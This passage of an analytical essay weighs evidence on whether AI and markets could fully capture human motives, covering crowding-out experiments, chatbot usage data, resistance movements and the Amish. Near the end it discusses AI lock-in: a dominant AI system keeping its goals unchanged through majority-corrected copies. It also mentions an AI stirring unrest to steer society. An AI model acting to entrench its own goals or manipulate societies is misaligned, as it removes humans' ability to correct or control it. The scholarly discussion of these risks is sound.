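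Assistants may also make people's styles more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people who used language models wrote better short stories, or felt more productive, while their work became more similar to other people's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), suggestions moved writing towards Western styles. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) examined 6,875 essays and found that AI made their structure more alike under some instructions and more varied under others.

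Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no increase in similarity. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. In a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Students who had used AI to explain things kept their advantage, while those who had let it write for them did not, though the students had chosen how to use it.

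Some skills hold up less well. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Whether an assistant adds to a person's abilities or replaces them seems to depend largely on which part of the work she gives it.

### What experiments on individuals miss

Nearly all these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can miss changes that affect everyone. Suppose AI assistants raise people's average rating of how polished a condolence letter should be from 40 to 60, on a scale from 0 to 100. A researcher then takes the assistant away from 500 people for a month. Their average falls only to 59, because their friends still send polished letters. The experiment correctly measures a 1-point effect of one person's access, but it misses the other 19 points because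 they affected both those who lost the assistant and those who kept it.

In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it. But they would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. An experiment that removes the app from one student at a time would not measure this effect, because each student is still surrounded by people who use it.

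Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students at colleges with and without it. They reported in 2022 that its arrival had worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. That effect is fairly small, even though comparing whole colleges also captures the effects students had on one another. But these students had grown up without Facebook, and the study had no campus without it to follow for decades.

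Comparisons over time can also detect changes that reach everyone. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts and found weaker ones in texts written since language models became available. When the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, the traces became much weaker still, which suggests how much further they could fade. But a comparison over time has no control group, and other things that changed in those years could also have weakened the traces.

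No study has a control group that grew up without feeds and assistants in an otherwise similar society. Children in communities that avoid the internet differ from other children in too many ways to serve as one. Even studies of adults can be too short to detect slow changes. Political identities might take much longer than a few weeks to shift, though opinions on current issues may change faster, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*.

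People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Some think the small effects weaken the claim of total capture. If feeds already controlled what people believed, removing an algorithm for three months should have changed those beliefs. A quarter of the companion users who answered again after a year had stopped using their companions, which total capture would have prevented. Others think the experiments cannot detect the effect that matters, because it works slowly and reaches everyone, including the control groups.

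The second view is right about the limits of the method, but a method's inability to detect a large effect is not evidence that the effect exists. The method could not distinguish a society that had moved by 20 points from one that had not moved at all. Direct evidence supports the first view, though it mostly covers adults, single products and periods of up to a year. It counts strongly against the idea that today's systems have already captured most of their users, but we can infer much less from it about people who will have had an assistant since childhood.

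Better evidence would have to come from changes that affect a whole community at once. Australia made such a change in December 2025, when it began requiring the largest social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Researchers can compare children just above and below that age, and Australian children with those elsewhere. But many children will find ways around the rule, and researchers will have to wait years to see what the youngest children want as adults.

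## Have markets and technology crowded out other motives so far?

AI systems are too new for anyone to have observed their effects over a lifetime, but markets and industrial machinery have shaped daily life for generations. If markets and machines tend to leave people with only economic and technological motives, other motives should already be weaker where they have spread furthest. Economists use the term "crowding out" for the weakening of moral or social motives by payment or market competition, and they have looked for it in laboratories, day-care centres and villages. Surveys seldom measure whether people want a machine to run better for its own sake, so the evidence mostly concerns money.

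### Selfish people or selfish situations

*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviewed how markets might change what people value. Prices can lead people to compare things they had never compared before. Payment for a task can reduce people's interest in the task itself. Brief dealings with strangers give them less reason to build a reputation for kindness. Jobs also train habits that people take home, and all of this can affect how they bring up their children.

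The Tiv of Nigeria are one of his examples. They used to trade food and household goods separately from prestige goods, for which brass rods served as a kind of money. People passed moral judgement on exchanges between the two. When general-purpose money arrived, everything was priced in the same unit and the separation broke down. In Rwanda, families had to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but custom did not require them to share land they had bought.

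Behaviour can change in this way without a change in motives. Bowles counts something as a preference only if it continues to explain what a person does in other situations. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues asked people to divide ten dollars with a stranger. People offered less when the researchers called the division an exchange and made them earn the right to propose it by winning a quiz. From experiments like this, Bowles concluded that market-like situations draw out a selfishness people already have, rather than making them more selfish in general. He thought selfish choices in these situations might become lasting preferences, but he knew of no evidence that the effect of a market setting lasts after people leave it.

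### A fine for late parents

The best-known study of crowding out took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher stayed behind if they were late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child collected at least ten minutes late, and dropped it after twelve weeks. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

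| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall in the four weeks after it ended. The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them buy her time instead. If so, a small fine removed a social motive, and ending the fine did not bring it back in that time.

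But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which no motive changes. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might have excluded their child. Once the fine began, they had reason to believe 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced, and they still believed it after the fine ended.

Payment seems to discourage people most when they already have another reason to act. Bowles describes a field experiment from 1974 with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. An offer of payment made people with a strong record of giving substantially less likely to donate. It seemed to make those with little motivation slightly more likely to donate, though that difference could have been due to chance. Bowles adds that close supervision and deadlines can also reduce people's interest in a task, so the cause may be a feeling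 of being controlled, which can arise without a market.

In *Economic incentives and social preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often crowded out social motives but could also strengthen them. Bowles's later book, *The Moral Economy*, recommends combining incentives with moral messages, according to Kranton's (2019) review. A French city did something similar when it introduced a fine for late parents. It stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff and tied the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income. Lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa.

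### Paying to spare a mouse

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported an experiment on whether markets make people care less about harm to others. Participants could take money or save a surplus laboratory mouse that would otherwise have been killed. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less. Other participants bargained in pairs, with a buyer and a seller deciding how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72% accepted 10 euros or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers did.

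This evidence that markets weaken moral motives may be weaker than it looks. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone chose only once, while the pairs bargained ten times. A seller who accepted a low price in any round counted as willing to let the mouse die.

Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

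| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between one round without a market and ten rounds with a market is 33 percentage points, somewhat larger than the 26 points in the mouse study. But nearly all of the 33-point gap comes from the number of rounds, and the small differences between the rows could be due to chance.

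The increase came from people who wavered. Without a market, nearly 60% of those who decided ten times changed their price at least once. In their least generous round, about 90% of these people would take 10 francs or less, but only 42% would in their most generous round. An app that repeats an offer every evening can exploit such wavering, because one yes is enough. But one lapse in ten does not mean the buyer's values have changed. Bartling and colleagues caution that markets may erode moral values in ways their experiment did not test.

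### Forty-five experiments on competition

The mouse study shows how much a result can depend on one design choice. To address this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an experiment on the same question, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and could lie. Those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

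On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 47th percentile. Results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so if they also follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs. There was no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly.

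In 26 of the 45 designs, the behaviour under study affected a person's chance of winning. People in the puzzle experiment may therefore have lied more only because lying paid better. The slider experiment is a better test of motives, because the contest was over before anyone decided what to give. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two kinds of design produced different effects, though they had too few designs to detect a modest difference.

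These results are evidence against a large, general effect of competition, but only over short periods. The participants competed online with strangers for small sums. Working for twenty years in a sales team that fires its weakest member every year might change a person more.

### Fairness to strangers in fifteen societies

Comparing societies that have lived with markets for different lengths of time can provide evidence on slower effects. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) compared 2,148 people from 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and townspeople in Missouri. In one game, a person chose how to divide a day's local wage with an anonymous stranger, who had no say. The researchers measured a community's involvement in markets by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew,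 hunted or fished.

Average gifts ranged from 26% of the money in one population to 47% in another. People in communities that bought more of their food tended to give more, the opposite of what simple crowding out would predict. After the researchers accounted for religion, income, education and other differences, gifts were about 3.4 percentage points larger for each additional 20 percentage points of food that a community bought. Two other games, in which other people could punish a low offer, showed the same pattern, but the difference was smaller.

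The Au and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea were exceptions, giving generously although they bought little of their food. It is also unclear whether markets make people fairer, since people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade with them. Henrich and his colleagues suggest that markets and norms of fairness helped each other spread.

The games measured only how people treat strangers. A forager who gives little to an anonymous partner may share every animal he kills with his neighbours. Duties to relatives could weaken while fairness to strangers grows, as the Rwandan land sales suggest. So markets may redirect kindness from kin to strangers without necessarily reducing it overall.

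### Working hours and time with children

Higher wages make each hour of work more rewarding, so people who cared only about income would have little reason to work less as they grew richer. Yet working hours have fallen. Full-time workers in industrial countries worked roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1870, according to 2007 estimates by Michael Huberman and Chris Minns. Workers now average about 1,800 hours in the United States and 1,350 in Germany, although these figures include part-time jobs. Laws and trade unions account for some of the fall, but many who fought for shorter hours wanted the time for themselves and their families.

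The fall in working hours is less impressive when the whole population is counted. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated in 2009 that Americans had about as much leisure per person in 2005 as in 1900, partly because women's paid work had risen while men's had fallen. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, who defined leisure differently, found that it had grown by at least four hours a week between 1965 and 2003. Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that very long hours had become more common among American men after 1979, especially among the highly paid, who could best afford to work less.

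Parents have been spending more time on their children, which is hard to explain by income. Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas compared time diaries from 11 Western countries and found that between 1965 and 2012, mothers' average time on child care rose from 54 to 104 minutes a day, and fathers' from 16 to 59. But competition may explain some of the increase. Garey and Valerie Ramey argued in 2010 that educated American parents were spending more time on their children because places at good universities had become harder to get. A father who drives his son to three activities a week may be doing it out of love, worry about his son's future income, or both.

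### What people say they value

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, argued from the 1970s onwards that economic growth weakens economic motives. He thought people care most about whatever was scarce when they were young, so those who grew up hungry or in danger put income and order first, while those who grew up secure take both for granted and care more about expressing themselves and having a say in decisions.

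He tested this by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He classed those who chose the first two as materialists and those who chose the last two as postmaterialists. Around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in six Western European countries, but by the early 2000s the two groups were roughly equal in size.

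Critics doubted that the questions measured lasting values. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that people stop choosing rising prices as a priority when inflation falls, even if they now worry about unemployment instead. The test then counts them as less materialist, although their concerns are still economic. Scott Flanagan argued that the questions mixed attitudes to money with attitudes to authority.

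Another long survey shows almost the opposite trend. In 1967, a little over 40% of new American college students said it was very important or essential to be very well off financially. By 2015, more than 80% did. The share who said the same about developing a meaningful philosophy of life fell from about 86% to less than half. College also became more expensive and attracted a wider range of students, so the shift does not only reflect changing values among similar students. The survey is still the best evidence here that economic motives have grown at the expense of others. It also partly fits Inglehart's theory, which predicts that people will care more about money when they feel less secure.

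### Why people have fewer children

Women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. In South Korea, the average was 0.72 in 2023. Someone who believes the claim of total capture could see this decline as economic motives overriding one of the strongest motives people have.

Some economic explanations partly support this view. Gary Becker argued that rising wages make a parent's time more expensive, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Bowles mentions smaller families, women's paid work and feminist values as signs that economic change can alter what people value. High rents and long working hours may also make couples delay having children until it is too late.

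But women also have fewer children because fewer children die, contraception works, and more women can refuse a life they never wanted. In 2012, Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas that received a television network whose soap operas showed small families. This is evidence that technology can change a personal intention, although the new intention was not necessarily economic. In 2022, Melissa Kearney and colleagues reported that measurable changes in the economy explained little of the fall in American births after 2007, and suggested that young adults' priorities had changed.

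A woman who has one child instead of three may want a career, but she may also want sleep, friends or more time with that child. In many rich countries, people also say they want more children than they have. Where that is true, housing, work or the lack of a partner has kept them from having those children. That would be a serious loss of control over their lives, but not psychological capture, because they still want the children.

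### What people ask chatbots to do

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that over 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games or role-play.

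OpenAI has since released a longer data series, for which an AI model sorted a million messages a month from adult users by purpose. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help had fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The data leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they understate how much people use AI for work.

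The share of requests unrelated to work is only a rough guide to motives. A tenant who asks how to reduce her electricity bill has an economic motive outside work, and a nurse who asks how to calm a frightened patient has another kind of motive on the job. The share may also have risen because new users joined, rather than because existing users changed. Still, about two-thirds of what people ask this version of the tool is unrelated to their jobs, even though it could help them earn more. Together with the evidence on competition, fairness and time with children, this counts against psychological capture, in which people come to have only economic and technological motives.

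### When private life earns money for someone else

Functional capture is harder to rule out, because companies can turn leisure, friendship and care into products without changing why people want them. For example, Rijo notes that OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT only on the Free and Go plans, where people use it least for work. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% on the Go plan had nothing to do with work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes both personal and professional use as sources of economic value.

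Suppose a man on ChatGPT's free plan asks for help planning his father's eightieth birthday party, sees an advertisement for a caterer, and hires her. He is acting out of love, and OpenAI and the caterer both earn money. Neither his request nor the caterer's receipt shows whether the party would happen if nobody profited from it.

Finding out whether family parties meet the condition for functional capture would require seeing what happens when nobody can profit from them. If the caterer closes and the assistant stops giving free advice, the son may still bake a cake and phone his relatives. If most people in his position did the same, family parties would not meet the condition, because they would survive without serving the economy. If the parties died out although people still longed to hold them, that would be evidence for functional capture. Under psychological capture, people would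 stop wanting to celebrate with their fathers unless the guests included useful business contacts.

Companies regularly close services that clubs, families and friends rely on, and each closure is a chance to see whether these groups keep gathering without the service. Researchers would need to count the gatherings that continued, including those in people's kitchens, which appear in no company's records.

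## What could keep capture from becoming total?

Capture would not be total if some people kept acting from motives such as love, fairness or curiosity. Many do now, but that does not show that some always will. Human nature, secret dissent, political resistance and the variety of human communities might keep producing such people. All four have frustrated rulers and employers before, but AI could weaken each of them.

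### Social, but never fully socialised

Dennis Wrong (1961), in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology*, accused his fellow sociologists of exaggerating how completely a society forms its members. Thomas Hobbes had asked in the seventeenth century why people do not constantly rob and attack one another. Talcott Parsons and other sociologists of Wrong's day answered that people absorb their society's norms and seek approval by living up to them. Wrong objected that this alone could not explain revolutions, or why people ever feel that society is forcing them to do something.

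Dennis Wrong preferred Sigmund Freud's account, in which someone who has absorbed a norm will feel guilty for breaking it but may break it anyway. A clerk can believe in hard work, call in sick to go fishing, and feel bad about it all day. Wrong also pointed out that "socialisation" has two meanings. Everyone becomes human through contact with others, for example by learning to speak, but it doesn't follow that the values of one society make up the whole person. The body and its drives remain, so a human being is "a social though never a fully socialized creature".

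The history of Israel's kibbutzim supports him. In most of these communes, children slept in a children's house from infancy, partly because the founders wanted to loosen the hold of the family. Many women who had grown up this way wanted more time with their own children, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up the practice. But most have also given up equal pay, which suggests that economic motives are hard to remove too.

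Wrong's argument is therefore less comforting than it first appears. The drives that he thought resist socialisation include the desire for material goods, which a market economy has no reason to suppress. A need can also survive while a company supplies a machine to meet it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a study of children at home with robots designed to give touch and warmth. The robots could not speak, yet within days the children had formed strong bonds with them and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away.

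### How hard people are to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points to a different part of human nature, people's tendency to check what others tell them. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) expects this tendency because people who readily believed harmful messages would have done badly during evolution, and he finds it in psychological experiments. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, people's most basic check is to compare a claim with what they already believe. The more the two conflict, the more likely people are to reject the claim, unless someone gives them a good argument for it.

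In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argued that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by priests, politicians and advertisers have failed. UnHerd's review of the book reports that even Nazi propaganda did not win most people over. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that Nazi radio broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and backfired in places with little. This supports Mercier, though propaganda that only encourages people who already agree can still help cause a catastrophe. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that writers have exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that deception is as rare or unsuccessful as Mercier thinks.

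AI may also lack the features that people use to judge a speaker. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that Mercier is right about human speakers because a confident person has interests that a listener can take into account and risks her reputation if she is wrong. A chatbot can sound just as confident without risking anything. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI-written text may not trigger defences that evolved for judging people. This fits the experiment with the debaters, in which people were poor at sensing how much of what they heard was false.

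People may learn to be more careful. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* cites research in which deceptive advertisements made people sceptical even of unrelated advertisements from other sources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers whether people might respond to very persuasive AI by becoming more stubborn in general. That would protect them from manipulation, but a man who believes nothing his AI assistant says will also ignore a correct warning that two of his medicines are dangerous together.

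Mercier's argument also covers only capture through messages, which are what vigilance works on. A woman who opens a video feed every night out of habit has not accepted any claim she could have checked.

### Changing the needs themselves

Wrong's and Mercier's arguments both rely on a mind that evolution shaped long ago, but drugs can already alter parts of it. Some people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which imitate a chemical messenger in the brain, to help them move. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, about 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem with gambling, buying, sex or binge eating, compared with 7% of those not taking them. Compulsive buying is a motive that shops can profit from, though nobody prescribed the drugs for that reason. Such problems often fade when a doctor lowers the dose.

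Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce something like an intention. Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery, and reported in 2009 that a current in one region made patients want to move a hand, an arm or a foot. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed inactive. In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported that stimulating a deeper region made two patients with epilepsy feel that trouble was coming and that they were determined to get through it.

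An urge to move a hand is far from a settled plan, and the determination had no particular object. Longer treatment has had more specific effects. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a Dutch man who received a permanent implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and, some months later, developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs. Whenever the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. In a more disturbing case from 1986, a woman with an implant for chronic pain found that it also gave her erotic pleasure, and she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

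She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and she came close to losing the ability to revise an intention. But these treatments required a surgeon for each patient, and nobody has used them to give a person a chosen plan, let alone a love of profit. Genetic change is further off, because many genes with small individual effects influence human motives. Laying hens still have the urge to find a nest, even after a century of breeding.

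Changing human needs might not require force, though. Hunger is as old a need as any, and millions of people now pay for a weekly injection that reduces it, most of them for good reasons. If a similar drug made dull work absorbing, an employee might take it gladly, and after a few years her colleagues might find it hard to keep their jobs without it. Human nature is therefore an obstacle to capture only as long as people cannot easily change it, or choose not to.

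### Dissent that nobody records

People can also obey without agreeing. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, soon after combine harvesters had replaced much of the paid work of poor families. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he described how the poor were polite to landowners in person but mocked them in private, worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice and sometimes damaged the machines. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he called what people say out of their rulers' hearing a "hidden transcript".

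The Malaysian villagers may have come to see the harvesters as inevitable, but not as fair. Their dissent shows that psychological capture had failed, but it is much weaker evidence against functional capture, because the harvesters stayed.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt studied regimes that tried to remove private dissent too. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she argued that the Nazi and Soviet camps were laboratories for total domination, which would reduce each person to a bundle of predictable reactions. She thought the camps had come very close to this with some prisoners. But she ended later editions of the book by saying that every person who is born can begin something new: "This beginning is guaranteed by each new birth." On this view, a regime can never make its domination total, because it has to start again with each child.

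The hidden transcript depends on places where rulers aren't listening. Scott allowed that domination might go deeper if rulers could isolate people from one another and watch them constantly. Such surveillance used to require an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people, and it still didn't hear most conversations. Suppose each of those 16 million people speaks 16,000 words a day, phones record and transcribe them all, and a language model can read a million words for 10 cents. Reading all of it would cost about 26,000 dollars a day, or 9 million dollars a year, enough to pay perhaps 200 officers.

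Even then, the authorities would learn what people said, but not always what they thought. People who know that someone is listening learn to keep quiet, so such a system might produce perfect obedience without ending private dissent. That dissent might not survive for several generations, though, because children mostly learn it from other people.

Arendt's argument is open to a similar reply. A newborn can begin something new, but whoever brings her up affects what she will want to begin. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans born in the 1930s, who went to school under the Nazis, remained more antisemitic around 2000 than Germans born earlier or later. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to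 disappear.

In both cases, the state's influence lasted for decades but was far from complete. Only a minority of the Germans born in the 1930s held extreme antisemitic views in those surveys, and East Germans brought down their government in 1989 after forty years of its schooling. But children in both dictatorships had parents and grandparents who remembered life before the regime, and many East Germans watched West German television. If an AI system were a child's tutor, playmate and storyteller, and had brought up her parents too, she might have no such outside influence. The historical record cannot show what would happen to her, because no regime has controlled a childhood so completely.

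An AI tutor could also have the opposite effect. A girl in a closed religious sect or a dictatorship might get her first honest answer from one, as long as its leaders had not chosen the tutor's answers.

### When societies push back

Jedlička argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out much of this resistance. He mainly criticizes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. In his view, both include feedback loops that make the risks worse but omit those that counteract them, as a thermostat does when it turns down the heating in a warming room. Job losses, for example, might lead to strikes and then to new rules that slow the losses. He considers these scenarios technologically determinist because the people in them mostly watch events without trying to change them.

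Jedlička's charge is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how one part of society might correct another. But he is right that they say little about open conflict. He reads them as assuming that AI-assisted security forces would put down a revolt, and that assumption needs an argument.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He notes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and they judged the farm labourers the most successful machine-breakers of the nineteenth century. Recent resistance to AI includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training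 data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than the Luddites did because many of them are highly skilled professionals.

The economic historian Karl Polanyi described resistance on a larger scale in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that nineteenth-century governments deliberately built a market society in which labour and land were for sale like any other goods, and that people then defended themselves against it by winning factory inspection, social insurance, tariffs and limits on working hours. Conservatives passed such laws in some countries and liberals in others, often without any general theory. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," Polanyi wrote. He also saw fascism as a response to the failures of market society, so he did not think this protection always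 ended well.

Individuals also push back through psychological reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone is threatening or has removed. In an early experiment, Jack Brehm and colleagues (1966) had students rate several records and promised that they could choose one to keep. When the researchers later said that one of the records was unavailable, students tended to rate it more highly than before. Jedlička expects some people to react this way to AI systems that watch them or tell them what to do, and others to become attached to the systems and defend them. However, people feel reactance only when they notice a threat to their freedom, so someone who thinks a recommendation was their own idea would not resist it.

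Public opinion in the United States already favours slower development. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. In February, 63% had said "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls offered different answer choices, so they do not show whether opinion changed in between.

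Opinions like these may not restrain anybody. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Yet fewer than half of those surveyed thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China, while about eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control. Voters who want a change also need a candidate to support, and Labow notes that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

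Polanyi's history suggests that international competition does not always stop countries from protecting workers. In 1847, while competing with many other countries, Britain limited the hours of women and young people in textile factories to ten a day, and its rivals later passed similar laws. But those governments needed healthy workers and soldiers, which a government that relied on machines would not need.

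Countries may also regulate AI differently. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter laws and the Chinese Communist Party's tight control with the mostly voluntary American approach, and expects AI to develop at different speeds. Different rules leave more places where exceptions to capture can survive, unless the country with the fewest limits comes to dominate the rest.

He does not claim that resistance will succeed. People whose jobs depend on AI may form a powerful bloc to defend it, and a failed revolt can strengthen those already in power. He adds in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest, or even start it to steer a society. He mainly concludes that the future could go in many directions, which makes a smooth slide into total capture less likely but does not rule it out.

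### Rival systems and communities that say no

Competing AI systems can limit one another, as when two chatbots push a man's opinion in opposite directions. This protects people only if the systems have different goals. Suppose three companies run video feeds, one left-wing, one right-wing and one religious. The companies disagree about almost everything, but each earns more when people watch longer. People's politics might stay as varied as before while they spend every evening watching.

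Communities with different purposes are a better safeguard. The Amish, a Christian group mostly in the United States, are the best-known example. Each local church decides which technologies its members may use, often by asking how a device would affect family and community life. Many churches forbid members to own a car but allow them to hire a driver. Some keep the telephone in a shed outside so that it doesn't interrupt dinner.

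The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to more than 400,000 now, or about 3.5% a year. They have large families, and roughly 85% of their children join the church as adults. In numbers of people, the Amish have grown much faster than their neighbours, unlike the group in the earlier growth-rate example, which was assumed to grow more slowly because it gave up efficiency.

The Amish still depend on the society around them. They buy land, sell furniture to outsiders and go to ordinary hospitals. They also rely on legal exemptions, such as the 1972 Supreme Court decision that let them end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. If machines made farmland far more expensive, or a government stopped granting exemptions, the community could shrink quickly. Still, their reasons for worshipping in one another's homes and refusing to own cars are not economic, and they have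 kept up these practices for generations beside one of the most technologically advanced societies in the world.

### If a single system won

All these safeguards depend on other people or groups, such as a rival company, another country or a neighbour who remembers how things used to be. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered what might happen without them. Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions becomes so stable that nothing is likely to change it. Past dictatorships ended because the ruler died, his successor wanted something else, his officials turned against him or a foreign army arrived. An AI system as capable as people would not have to age or hand over to a successor. Once it had overwhelming military and economic power, foreign armies would not threaten it either.

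Such a system would also have to prevent its own goals from drifting. Finnveden and colleagues proposed that it could store many copies of its goals and correct any copy that changed. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the system restores them all every year to the version that most copies share. With five copies, an error could persist only if at least three were corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million. With nine copies, the chance that a majority would be corrupted is about 1 in 8 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that institutions built on such systems could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

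The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies with a shared design flaw would not. Preserving a text is also easier than preserving its meaning. A system told to maximise "output" might keep the word intact for a million years and then accept a clever but mistaken argument about what counts as output. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, whose author takes lock-in seriously, still describes that author's earlier discussion of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy".

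Lock-in also conflicts with Landry and Ellen's argument that error correction cannot stop the drift towards what machinery needs, since that drift would prevent anyone from fixing a system's values in place for millions of years. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that a system can keep its values for that long, the drift is not inevitable.

Whoever controlled the system might lock in values that aren't economic, such as a religion, a nation's glory or the comfort of one family. They might also choose a rule that protects communities like the Amish for as long as the system lasts. Lock-in would produce total capture only if a single system won, stayed stable, had technological or economic goals, and had some reason to control what people want instead of ignoring or killing them.

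### What one exception would prove

A single lasting exception would disprove the claim of total capture. Capture is incomplete today because the Amish are an exception, as are all the wild plants and microbes that serve no industry.

The claim about the future is harder to test, because an exception that exists now may disappear in a century. Refuting it requires a good reason to think that at least one exception will survive whatever machines, markets and governments do. None of the safeguards guarantees that. But defending the claim is harder than refuting it, because it requires showing that every safeguard will fail everywhere and permanently.

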